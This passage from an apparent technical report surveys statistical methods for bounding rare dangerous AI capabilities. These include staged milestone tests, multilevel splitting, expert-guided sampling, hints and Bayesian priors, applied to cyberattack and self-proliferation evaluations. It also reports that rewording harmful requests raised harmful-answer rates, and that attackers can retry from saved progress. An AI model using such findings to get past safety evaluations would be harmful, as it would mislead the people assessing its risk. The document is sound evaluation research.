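Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to this benchmark, which uses more than four billion random inputs to establish true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found that importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton had kept zeros from ruining the scores by adjusting each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which testers would not have for a risk they had never measured.

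The best earlier method based on activations splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so that 1,000 real activations yield a million artificial ones. This assumes that the parts are independent, and Parulekar and Liu found that it tends to overestimate rare probabilities. Their own method starts with activations drawn from a fitted distribution and raises a threshold in steps. At each step it keeps the activations closest to producing the token, then makes slightly altered copies to replace the rest. The final estimate is the product of the shares that passed each step. If half pass at each of 20 steps, the estimate is about one in a million. (Testers can also split a task itself into stages, which is a different technique.)

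This method had less overall bias, but its errors varied more from token to token. It did better when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, while the older method did better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily, as one might for a dangerous capability. All these results come from models with one to four layers and concern a single token, so they are far from showing that the method could estimate an agent's chance of completing an attack. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not certified bounds, because the fitted distribution may be wrong and some of the artificial activations may not correspond to any real input.

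### Two tails that fit the same test

In the worked example, the line fitted to 1,000 queries gives a forecast of 0.04% for the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries. Suppose that one query in 10,000 uses a wording that works half the time, and that all the others follow the line. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none with that wording, in which case the testers would see the same kind of data and fit the same line. But 100,000 queries would contain about ten with that wording, so the highest probability would be 50%, about 1,200 times the forecast.

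The test data are only 1.1 times as likely under the forecast's assumption as under this alternative. Testers would need to run about 30,000 queries without encountering such a wording to rule it out with 95% confidence, and with that many queries they would hardly need to extrapolate.

Harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly affect a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from $5\times10^{-12}$ to 0.15%. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewrites produced harmful answers sooner, but a chance as small as $5\times10^{-12}$ can't be checked that way.

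Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewritten requests to accurately predict the highest risk among the other 70%. But they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups. The result shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, but not that it would work for a new kind of request.

### Why a forecast is not an upper bound

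A 95% upper confidence bound is too low at most 5% of the time if its assumptions hold. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low 34% of the time, even though the later queries came from the same source as the test queries. Testers could multiply each forecast by a safety margin, but they would have to choose the margin from cases where someone could measure the true rate, then apply it to rarer events whose rates nobody can measure.

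Importance sampling can provide a valid bound, but not one far below 1/*n* without further assumptions. Suppose testers flip a fair coin before each run to choose between the original model and the altered one. Each run is then at least half as likely to succeed as a run of the original model. If 1,000 of these runs all fail, the 95% upper bound on the original model's success rate is 0.6%, twice the bound from 1,000 failures of the original model alone. To justify a smaller upper bound, testers would have to show that the altered model makes every important route to success more likely.

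## Can a long task be tested in stages when the whole is never completed?

A model that never finishes a long task may still manage parts of it, and testers can measure those parts separately. They divide the task into milestones, or intermediate results, and start the model at each one with the earlier work already done. In a network attack, for example, they might give the model a stolen password and see whether it can take over a server with that password.

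Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced this milestone method in 2024 to study self-proliferation, meaning an AI agent's ability to spread or sustain itself. As Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, explain, the method assumes that the model can only complete the task by passing every milestone in a fixed order. The chance of completing it is then a product:

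$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\times P(M_2 \mid M_1)\times\cdots\times P(M_n \mid M_{n-1})$$

Testers estimate the chance of passing the first milestone from the start, then the chance of passing each later milestone after passing the one before it. They use a separate set of runs for each estimate and multiply the results to estimate the chance of passing every milestone.

Suppose a task has four milestones and the model has a 10% chance at each, which gives it a 0.01% chance of completing the whole task. A hundred attempts at the whole task will almost certainly all fail, but a hundred runs at each milestone should produce about ten successes at each, enough for a rough estimate. The standard deviation of the estimated success rate for the whole task is 0.1 percentage points with whole-task attempts and 0.006 percentage points with staged runs. Højmark and colleagues prove that, if the milestone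 success rates can be multiplied in this way, staging never increases the variance when each milestone gets as many runs as the whole task would have had.

### Forty failures, counted two ways

The method can also give an upper bound on the success rate when the model fails every run at every milestone. The DeepMind study used a 97.5% confidence level, so the bounds here do too. If the model fails all 40 runs of the whole task, the upper bound is $1-0.025^{1/40}$, or 8.8%.

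Now suppose that the testers instead make ten runs at each of four milestones, and all forty fail. If the success rates are $p_1$ to $p_4$, the probability of this record is

$$(1-p_1)^{10}(1-p_2)^{10}(1-p_3)^{10}(1-p_4)^{10}$$

The testers can exclude any set of rates that makes this probability less than 2.5%. Among the sets that remain, the product of the four rates is largest when they are all equal. The equation is then $(1-p)^{40} = 0.025$, which again gives 8.8%. The model has to succeed at all four stages, so the bound on completing the task is $0.088^4$, or about 0.006%. Testers would need about 61,000 failures at the whole task to get a bound that low.

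The more pieces the testers cut the task into, the lower the bound falls, even though the total number of runs stays the same:

| Milestones | Failures at each | 97.5% upper bound on one complete attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 20 | 0.78% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.006% |
| 8 | 5 | 0.0000004% |

All of the gain from testing in stages comes from multiplying the stages' success rates. The product equals the chance of completing the whole task if the model must pass the milestones in order and each factor is the chance of passing a milestone after the model has reached that stage on its own. But runs from prepared states measure the chance of passing a milestone after testers have put the model at that stage. These chances can differ greatly, for example if a hidden fact about the network decides whether every stage succeeds.

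The gain disappears without the assumption that the measured rates multiply. If the testers assume only that the chance of completing the task, *q*, is no higher than the success rate at any one milestone, each of the forty runs had a chance of success of at least *q*. The probability that all forty fail is therefore at most $(1-q)^{40}$, and the bound is 8.8%, the same as for forty attempts at the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a matching result from software reliability. If a system fails only when all its components fail, and the failures can depend on each other in any way, testing the components separately gives no better a bound than testing the whole system.

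### The older method behind it

Physicists and engineers have estimated rare events in stages since 1951, when Kahn and Harris introduced the idea for simulations of how particles pass through a material. In the technique now called multilevel splitting, the simulation first runs until some particles reach an intermediate level, such as a certain depth. It then copies those particles, continues each copy independently, and records what share reaches the next level. The final estimate is the product of the shares. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) explains that this helps because each step from one level to the next is much more likely than the rare event itself, and so is easier to observe.

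*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) lists choosing the levels as one of the method's two main practical problems. Subset simulation solves it by setting each level from the results so far, as Parulekar and Liu do with a model's activations. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use subset simulation to estimate how often artificial prompts cause a language model to write an extremely long answer. In each round they keep the prompts with the longest answers and generate variations of them, until some answers reach a target length. Their method needed as few as 200 model answers. The estimated probabilities apply only to the artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in ordinary use.

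In both techniques, each new stage starts from states that the process itself reached. Parulekar and Liu note that the idealised form of splitting gives unbiased estimates only for the distribution it samples from. The DeepMind study instead used a human-written solution to prepare each starting state, so its estimates are not guaranteed to be unbiased.

When no run has completed a task, testers often have little choice but to test it in stages. Each later stage starts from a copy of a run that reached the previous milestone, so testing can't continue past the first milestone if no run reaches it. Testing in stages also requires a way to measure progress. If the goal is a long answer, answer length measures progress even when a prompt falls short of the target, but when an agent fails to break into a server, its transcript may not show how close it came.

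### A test against measured success rates

Højmark and colleagues checked the milestone method on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete. The tasks involved running programs, searching files and solving problems in logic or mathematics, and each had between two and eight milestones. They chose tasks in which each step depended on the one before, which should favour the method. They tested GPT-4o on six of the tasks and GPT-3.5-turbo on four easier ones.

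They ran each task 100 times from start to finish, instructing the model to submit an answer at every milestone. They also made 100 runs at each milestone. For every milestone after the first, they started each run from a randomly chosen transcript in which the model had passed the previous milestone. This is closer to multilevel splitting than starting from a human-written solution is.

Højmark and colleagues then graded the complete runs in two ways. Under the strict grading, a run succeeded only if the model submitted the right answer to every milestone in the right order. Under the looser grading, it succeeded if the final answer was right.

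| Task | Milestones | All milestones right, in order | Final answer right | Milestone estimate | Upper end of its 97.5% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a program twice | 2 | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Debugging | 2 | 30% | 40% | 36.4% | 45.2% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 20% | 25% | 17.6% | 23.2% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 72% | 76% | 66.6% | 75.3% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 38% | 48% | 31.7% | 39.8% |
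| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 46% | 79% | 39.2% | 47.7% |
| Food sales | 2 | 73% | 95% | 76.9% | 84.4% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 3 | 27% | 29% | 24.8% | 32.8% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 58% | 91% | 55.6% | 64.9% |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% |

Under the strict grading, the measured success rate was outside the interval for only one task. When only the final answer counted, it was outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, always above it. For a dangerous capability, underestimating the success rate is worse than overestimating it.

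Some of those seven misses are small enough that they could be chance. Each measured rate comes from only 100 runs, and the rates for the marathon and Collatz tasks are less than two percentage points above the interval. But chance can't explain the difference between the two gradings, because Højmark and colleagues applied both to the same runs. Of the 582 runs that ended with the right answer, 121, or about a fifth, had not passed every milestone as prescribed.

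The largest relative error was on the task with the lowest success rate, changing a program twice. The milestone estimate was 0.1%, compared with 1% under the strict grading and 3% when only the final answer counted. The error under the strict grading may have arisen because, when few runs pass a milestone, all the later runs start from those few transcripts, which may be poor. One task isn't enough to show that errors generally grow as success becomes rarer. But nearly all the other tasks had success rates above 20%, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the method works for a model that has never succeeded.

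### Routes that the milestones leave out

Højmark and colleagues attribute the underestimates to the other ways a model could complete the task. The milestones describe one way, and the product estimates the chance of completing the task that way. A model might do the steps in a different order, skip one, or find a solution the testers did not think of. Someone debugging a large program can often start with any of several faults. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as tasks become more complex, because a single list of milestones will then cover a smaller share of the possible solutions.

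*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark built on flaws in real software, shows how often a model can succeed by another route. An agent has to write an input that makes a program crash and then repair the program. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a crash, stopped it with a repair and kept the program passing its own tests in 19.2% of 615 tasks. The repair also fixed the flaw recorded in the benchmark in only 7.6% of tasks. In the other 11.6%, the model had apparently found and repaired something else, so a staged test built around the recorded flaw would miss those successes.

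Failures on one route do not limit the model's chance of succeeding by another. If ten failures at each of four milestones limit the chance of success by the prescribed route to 0.006%, and the model also has a 2% chance of succeeding by a route that nobody listed, its total chance is about 2%. Forty attempts at the whole task would have had a 55% chance of revealing that second route. Testers who use milestones therefore still need some complete attempts, scored only on the final result, and the bound from those attempts will be much weaker than the bound from the staged tests.

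### What a failed attempt erases

The bound of 0.006% applies to one complete attempt. If an attacker can retry, the risk also depends on how much progress the attacker loses with each failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study two extremes, and they count each try at a single milestone as one attempt. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the start, as might happen if a defender noticed the intrusion and removed the attacker from the network. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, as it might when writing malicious software on its own computer.

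Under full reset, the agent needs to pass all *k* milestones in a row. Within *B* attempts, an unbroken run of *k* successes can end at any of $B-k+1$ points. The chance of such a run ending at any one point is at most the product of the milestone success rates, and adding up these chances gives

$$P(\text{completion}) \le (B-k+1)\,p_1p_2\cdots p_k$$

Under full retention, the agent needs only *k* successes, however many failures come between them. If every milestone has the same small success rate *p*, the chance of completion is about $(Bp)^k/k!$ when this value is small. The corresponding approximation for full reset is $Bp^k$.

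Suppose a task has four milestones, and a model has a 1% chance of success at each and 100 attempts. Its chance of completing the task is about one in a million if every failure sends it back to the start (full reset), and 1.8% if it keeps its progress after a failure (full retention).

The amount of testing a developer needs differs just as much. Suppose they want to show, with 97.5% confidence, that an agent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of passing four milestones within a million attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that this takes about 1,200 failures under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. If the agent can save its progress once, halfway through, their approximate formula gives about 31,000.

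An attacker can often create save points on purpose. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that does this to collect training examples for agents that operate ordinary computer programs. It divides a task into milestones and saves both the workspace and the agent's context whenever a check shows that the agent has passed one. Later attempts start from the saved copy. It can also keep some failed states that look recoverable, so even a failed attempt at a milestone may leave useful progress, a possibility that the model of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues excludes. It is therefore safe to assume a full reset only where something outside the attacker's control, such as a defender or a consumable material, prevents saving.

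### One record, two very different budgets

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their bounds to a result from the DeepMind study. On a task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unassisted runs at each of four milestones. The DeepMind researchers reported that the chance of completing the task in one attempt was below one in 2,700, but made no claim about repeated attempts. Their figure is a Bayesian credible bound, which depends on a prior, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.006%.

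Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts an agent could make before the bound on its chance of completing the task exceeds 1%. Under full reset, the formula gives $(B-3)\times 0.00602\% \le 1\%$, which allows 169 attempts. The formula is slightly too cautious because it leaves out the attempts that the agent wastes on partly successful tries. A computer-assisted proof covering all success rates compatible with the record raises the limit to 185. Under full retention, the same forty failures keep the bound within 1% for only ten attempts.

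They also vary the numbers of milestones and failures, but keep the risk at 1% and the confidence at 97.5%. The figures for full reset come from the simpler formula.

| Milestones | Failures at each | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

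Increasing the trials at each of four milestones from 10 to 40 covers over 200 times as many attempts if a failure erases all progress (full reset), but less than four times as many if all progress is kept (full retention). Testers who don't know whether an attacker could save progress should use the lower figures. Even these are better than what whole attempts provide, since 40 failures at the whole task are too few to bring the risk from a single further attempt below 1%.

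These guarantees apply only if every run fails and the testers fixed the number of runs in advance. If the model passes any milestone even once, the rule gives no bound.

### Are prepared states as easy as real ones?

To apply these bounds to actual use, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues must assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in use, after any possible history, is never higher than its chance from the prepared state. They call this the transport assumption. It means that the prepared states must be no harder than the ones the agent would reach by itself. The milestone runs do not test this assumption.

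The assumption could fail in several ways. An agent that has explored a network for hours may remember details that a prepared summary leaves out. It may also learn from its failed attempts, so that its tenth try at a milestone is better than its first. And a network on which the agent has already passed two milestones may have unusually weak security.

*CyberGym-E2E* lets us compare prepared states with real ones, because it also measures how often agents can repair a program when given the crashing input and the crash log. GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 58.5% of the programs from this prepared start. In the full task, it produced a crash itself in 30.2% of cases. Multiplying the two rates predicts a success rate of 17.7%, but the actual rate was 20.7%, even counting only repairs that kept the program's own tests passing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, the prediction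 was too high, at 14.0% compared with an actual rate of 10.6%.

The flaws that an agent can find may also be easier to repair, which would make the prediction too low. Finding the flaw also uses part of each run's limit of $10 and 90 minutes, which would make the prediction too high. These errors are small, but the task has only two main stages, and errors multiply along with the success rates. If an agent's real chance at each of four milestones were twice its chance from the prepared state, its chance of completing the task would be 16 times as high. A bound of 0.006% would become about 0.1%, and the 1% risk over 169 attempts would become about 16%.

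If an agent reaches some milestones on its own, testers can check for this problem by comparing how often it goes on to succeed from those states with how often it succeeds from prepared ones. They could also make this comparison using a stronger model that gets further. Neither comparison is possible at a milestone that no model has reached unaided.

### What partial progress shows

When no run finishes a task, testers often report how far the runs got. The average number of steps completed shows that a model can do part of the task, but it may not show why the model failed. An average of half the steps might mean that every run stopped at the same obstacle, or that the runs failed at many different points.

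*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between failing before a model can use the ability under test and failing afterwards. In one of its simulated security tasks, an agent has to find a piece of information, carry out several other steps, and then use the information again. The task is meant to test whether the agent can retain and reuse what it found. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in five of 15 runs, but most of its failures don't show that it was bad at this, because in nine of the ten it never found the information. It succeeded in five of the six runs in which it did find it.

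In the transcripts, the model often seemed to try logging in through the wrong service instead of searching the web pages where the information was. Shao and colleagues tested this explanation on 92 new versions of the task. In some runs, they told the model which services used which protocol, but not where the information was. In others, they sent a message of the same length with no useful content. They excluded five pairs of runs because of technical errors. In the rest, the hint raised the share of runs that found the information from 65.5% to 95.4%, and final success from 64.4% to 94.3%.

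Across all versions of that experiment, 210 valid runs received a message, or reached the point where one was due, and found the information. Of these, 205 went on to succeed, so the later steps were hardly an obstacle for this model. If the first step had stopped every run, the testers would have seen only failures, even though one small hint could have led the model to succeed nearly every time.

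Claude Mythos Preview's early failures at Cooling Tower had the same limitation, since they gave hardly any evidence about the industrial stages that it never reached. Prepared starts can fill that gap. They also show whether the model is one step away from completing the task or would still fail at every later stage. (When a model can't pass a milestone even from a prepared start, an expert can choose among its proposed steps, a method that the next section covers.)

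### When one stage is enough

A developer doesn't need to multiply success rates if one stage is both very hard for the model and necessary on every route. The chance of completing the task can't be higher than the chance of passing that stage. If the model fails all 299 attempts at that stage from a prepared state, the developer has 95% confidence that each complete attempt has less than a 1% chance of success, even if the model can do everything else. 299 failures at the whole task would give the same bound, but each run of a single stage costs less.

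Failure at one stage shows that a model can't complete the whole task only if two conditions hold. The prepared state it starts from must be no harder than one reached in a real attempt, and there must be no route that avoids the stage. Evidence for the second condition has to come from knowledge of the task, because failures at the stage can't show that the model has no way around it.

Choosing the stage after seeing the results weakens the bound. Suppose testers make ten runs at each of four stages and base their argument on whichever stage had no successes. If they had chosen that stage in advance, the 97.5% upper bound on its success rate would be 30.8%. A Bonferroni correction for the choice among four stages raises it to 39.8%.

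A single hard step offers little protection against an attacker who can save progress just before it and keep trying. At a success rate of 1%, such a step takes about 100 attempts on average. Three steps of the same difficulty, with no chance to save between them, take about a million. An attacker with 10,000 attempts would almost certainly get past the single step but would have only about a 1% chance of getting past all three. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, as the tolerated risk becomes very small, testers facing a mix of such stages should divide their runs equally among the steps that still protect the system and use almost none on the steps that an attacker will pass anyway.

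The hardest stage may also change from one model to the next. When Shao and colleagues repeated their experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same tasks and messages, the hint made the model less likely to find the information. Finding it also no longer reliably predicted success, because many more failures came later in the task. A developer who had treated the first step as the bottleneck for the older model would have to test the newer one at every stage.

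## What can be learned from how much help a model needs?

When a model can't pass a milestone even from a prepared start, testers can help it and record how much help it needs. The DeepMind study that introduced the milestone method also proposed a way to do this, called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model writes N possible next actions. The testers sort them by the probability the model gave each one, highest first. An expert then reads down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. The agent carries it out, and the process repeats until the run ends.

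The method treats each choice as information from the expert to the model, measured in bits. As Højmark and colleagues explain, it assumes in advance that the useful action will be at position *i* with probability $1/(i(i+1))$. That is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third, and the probabilities add up to 1. Learning that an event of probability *P* has happened provides $-\log_2 P$ bits, so a choice at position *i* provides $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits. To estimate the model's chance of completing the task alone, testers multiply the probabilities for all the steps.

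Suppose an expert guides a model through a five-step task:

| Step | Position chosen | Cost in bits | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.6 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.9 | 1/30 |
| Whole task | | 13.1 | 1/8,640 |

The method therefore estimates that the model would complete the task on its own about 0.012% of the time.

### Why easy steps look hard

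In steps 1 and 3, the model's most probable action was good, but the method still halved the estimate each time. If the first proposal is right at every step of a ten-step task, the estimate is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand, even if the model would complete the task nearly every time.

Højmark and colleagues attribute this error to an incorrect weight. They treat the method as a form of importance sampling in which the expert's help makes success more common, as the altered models of Angell and colleagues do. The correct weight for an outcome *x* is $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is its probability when the model works alone and $q(x)$ is its probability with the expert's help.

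If a quarter of the model's proposals at some step are useful and the expert picks one of those at random, each useful proposal comes up four times as often as it would without the expert, so the right weight is 1/4. In general, the right weight is the share of proposals that are useful. It is 1 when every proposal is useful, but expert best-of-N never uses a weight above 1/2.

The position of the first useful proposal is also a poor guide to that share. If 10% of proposals are useful and they come in random order, the expert will typically find the first one at about position seven. The weight is then 1/56, or 1.8%, when it should be 10%. The average weight over many runs would be 8.3%, which is nearly right, but only because the few runs with a useful proposal at the top of the list raise it so much. Testers who can do only a few runs will usually get an estimate that is far too low.

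Sorting the proposals by probability can also make the estimate too high. Suppose only one command is useful, the model writes it 10% of the time, and every other output is less likely. A list of 16 proposals has an 81% chance of including the command. When it does, sorting puts the command first, and the method gives it a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/10. Over five such steps, the method would estimate a success rate of 3.1% when the true rate is 0.001%. The estimate from expert best-of-N is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound.

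No formula can convert the number of bits into a success rate. Højmark and colleagues show this by adding trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task. Each step adds to the number of bits without making the task noticeably harder, so the easy task eventually requires as many bits as a hard one. Thirteen trivial steps, for example, require about as many bits as the five-step task in the table. A different assumption about the positions might reduce the problem, but it would still have to leave some probability for later positions, so the weight for the first position would be below 1.

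### The estimates against measured success rates

Højmark and colleagues tried the method on the same ten tasks they used to test milestones. They made three guided runs per task, with 16 proposals at each step, and compared the estimates with the share of 100 unaided runs that ended with the right answer.

| Task | Measured success rate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 0.4% |
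| Food sales | 95% | 5.5% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 0.2% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 0.4% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 48% | 1.7% |
| Debugging | 40% | 5.0% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 29% | 1.7% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 0.0% |
| Changing a program twice | 3% | 0.8% |

Every estimate was too low, and the method gave a lower success rate to the task the model almost always completed than to the one it almost never completed. The doubling task's estimate of 0.4% is what the formula gives if the expert picks the first proposal at all eight milestones. Højmark and colleagues left failed runs out of the averages, which should have raised the estimates.

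Each task was run only three times and, as in the milestone test, the tasks don't represent very hard ones. But the method estimated a success rate of 0.4% when the actual rate was 96%, so it can't support a claim that a model is unable to do something.

### Better weights

The expert can improve the estimate simply by counting all the useful proposals at each step instead of stopping at the first. If 8, 2, 12, 4 and 1 of the 16 proposals are useful at the five steps, the estimate is the product of those shares, or 0.07%. That is about six times the estimate from the positions in the first table.

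This count still depends on the expert's judgement. The estimate will be too low if the model could have recovered from some actions the expert rejected. It will be too high if the expert always continues from the best proposal, because the model alone would often continue from a worse one. If none of the 16 proposals is useful, the 95% upper bound on the useful share at that step is 17%.

Højmark and colleagues suggested adapting weighted ensemble sampling, a technique from physics that avoids having to work out how the expert changed the odds. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, did this for single answers to a fixed prompt. Suppose a model starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 1%. At a checkpoint, two of the unfinished answers look as if they may turn harmful. The method replaces those two with 50 copies that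 share their total weight of 2%, so each copy has a weight of 0.04%. It cuts the other 98 answers to 50, which share the remaining 98%. The original model then continues all 100. If five of the copies turn out harmful and none of the other answers do, the estimated chance of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%.

Liu, Didier and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average however the testers group the unfinished answers. The researchers group them using the model's internal representations, but testers could use an expert's opinion instead. A poor expert would make the estimate less precise without biasing it, whereas in expert best-of-N the expert's choices determine the result. They report that their method was more efficient than ordinary sampling on several safety tasks, but they did not test it on agents. For an attack on a network, testers would have to copy the state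 of the whole network at every checkpoint. The estimate is still zero if no copy succeeds.

### Hints and guided subtasks

Most evaluators who help a model give it hints and compare its results with and without them. They do not try to calculate its unaided success rate from how much help it needed.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which players have to find a secret text called a flag. In the guided version of a task, the model answers a series of questions that lead towards the flag, and the last answer is the flag itself. The questions can give away information. In one example, GPT-4o couldn't name the file that contained a flaw, but the next question included the file's name, and the model went on to find the flag.

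Guidance raised the total number of solved tasks across the eight models only from 31 to 35 out of 320. Four models improved, three did worse and one stayed the same. GPT-4o went from five solved tasks to seven and Llama 3.1 405B from three to six, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from seven to six. Each model had only one attempt per task, so chance could explain most of these differences. The step limits also differed, with 15 steps for the unguided task and five for each question in the guided version. No model solved the hardest task, which took the fastest human team almost 25 hours, even with a hint about the kind of attack to use.

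Hints made a larger difference in *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark of attacks on 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks. At the lowest of three hint levels, the agent gets only an address to start from. For web applications, the middle level adds which pages are vulnerable, and the highest adds the type of flaw. For networks, the middle level adds a map, and the highest adds specific weaknesses. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, which did best.

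| Target | Average without hints | At least one success in three attempts, without hints | Average with the fullest hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 16.1% | 28.2% | 33.0% |
| Company networks | 31.7% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

Three unaided attempts achieved almost as much as one attempt with full hints. An attacker who can retry may therefore not need the hints.

Testing a model with several levels of help also shows what it lacks. Telling agents which web pages were vulnerable raised their success rates by up to 21.8 percentage points, while also telling them the type of flaw had a smaller and less consistent effect. The agents' main difficulty was therefore finding the flaws. On company networks, the map barely helped several of the agents, because they still had to work out how to move from one machine to the next.

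A hint can also correct a mistake in the model's reasoning. *Memphis* (2026) describes a simulated project to make lamps on a budget, based on an AI agent's attempt to do the same in the real world. A model called Sol averaged 9.2 lamps per trial with a hint about suppliers and parts, and 1.0 without it. The hint included the information that phone stands work well. Without the hint, Sol rejected folding stands because it compared their price with that of an electrical part instead of with the budget. The hint also contained other information, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from correcting this mistake.

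### Increasing the help until the model succeeds

Some researchers measure the least help a model needs. *TRACE* (2026) defines a "Minimum Hint Rate", the smallest fraction of a correct solution that testers must give a model before its success rate reaches a target such as 90%. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes starting with no help and letting a user do more in each round until the agent succeeds. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), which tests agents on adventure games, a model playing a detective game got a hint only after 100 steps without progress. It completed every milestone within 758 turns, whereas without hints it had completed only one milestone in 1,000 turns.

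These measures avoid the faulty conversion from bits to probabilities, but a single run at each level of help can mislead. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time no matter how much help it gets. If testers run five rounds, giving more help each time, the model has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, and they would wrongly credit the help. Testers need several trials at each level to separate the effect of more help from the effect of more attempts.

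More help is also not always better. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave models increasingly long portions of a worked line of reasoning. For 68–75% of the problems, a model that succeeded with one portion could fail with a longer one, apparently because the extra steps distracted it. So a search for the smallest helpful hint may stop at one that happened to work, and a model that fails with a long hint might have succeeded with a shorter one.

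### What a failure with help rules out

In its 2025 system card for the models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI concluded that neither posed a high risk of carrying out network attacks on its own, partly because they had failed even with some help. OpenAI tested them on two simulated networks, one modelled on a small online shop and the other much simpler. It ran trials with no help, with a rough plan of the attack, and with part of the code needed to carry it out. On the shop network, the models failed all 30 trials without help and all 30 with the plan, but often succeeded with the code. The results on the simpler network, with 16 trials per setting, followed the same pattern.

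The 30 failures with the plan give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the success rate with the plan. If the plan did not make success less likely, the same bound applies to the unaided success rate. Each failure with the plan is then at least as strong evidence of a low unaided rate as an unaided failure, so testers can combine these 30 failures with the 30 unaided ones, which lowers the upper bound on the unaided rate to 4.9%. If they also knew that the plan at least tripled the chance of success, the 30 failures with the plan would alone give an upper bound of 3.2% on the unaided rate.

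The successes with the code strengthen this evidence because they show that a model could succeed in the test setup. The milestones also show where the models got stuck. With the plan, they got further into the shop network, but they needed the code to make the web server run their commands. OpenAI's conclusion covers only those models, and newer ones can do much more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of 11 multi-stage attack scenarios in a different test.

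All of this assumes that the help did no harm. But the hint from Shao and colleagues made Gemini 3.7 Flash less likely to find the information it needed, and a plan might steer a model away from a route it would have found by itself. Testers should therefore also run some trials without help, and check that the same hint improves results for another model or on an easier version of the task.

### What a success with help leaves open

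A success with help shows that the model can do the rest of the task once it has the missing information. How often it would succeed alone also depends on how often it would find that information. If *h* is the probability that it does, *a* its success rate with the information and *b* its success rate without it, then

$$p = ha + (1-h)b$$

Suppose a model succeeds at a task half the time when given a hint, and needs the information in the hint to succeed. If it would find that information by itself in one attempt out of ten, its success rate without the hint is 5%. If it would find it in one attempt out of 10,000, the rate is 0.005%. Trials with the hint would have the same success rate in both cases, so they can't show how often the model would succeed alone.

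*Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Bakker and Hastings, 2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 18 of 25 levels of a beginners' hacking game unaided and two more after minimal hints. The model could solve those two levels with a little help, but it may not have been close to solving them alone, because even a short hint can contain the one fact that the model would almost never have found.

The unaided success rate matters most when the worry is a model acting alone. A human attacker may already know what the hint says, for example from a published description of a software flaw. For that attacker *h* is 1, and the relevant rate is the one with the hint.

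## Can prior knowledge and results from other tasks tighten the bound?

After ten failures, the exact 95% upper bound on the success rate is 25.9%, whatever the testers knew beforehand. They often know something relevant, such as how the model did on similar tasks or how earlier models did on the same one. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with the test results. Testers start with a prior, a probability distribution over success rates that describes what they believed before the test, and use the results to update it to a posterior. The 95% credible bound is the success rate below which 95% of the posterior probability lies.

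### Ten failures under three priors

The usual prior for a success rate is a beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Since *n* failures have probability $(1-p)^n$, multiplying the two gives the posterior:

$$\text{Beta}(a,\,b) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Beta}(a,\,b+n)$$

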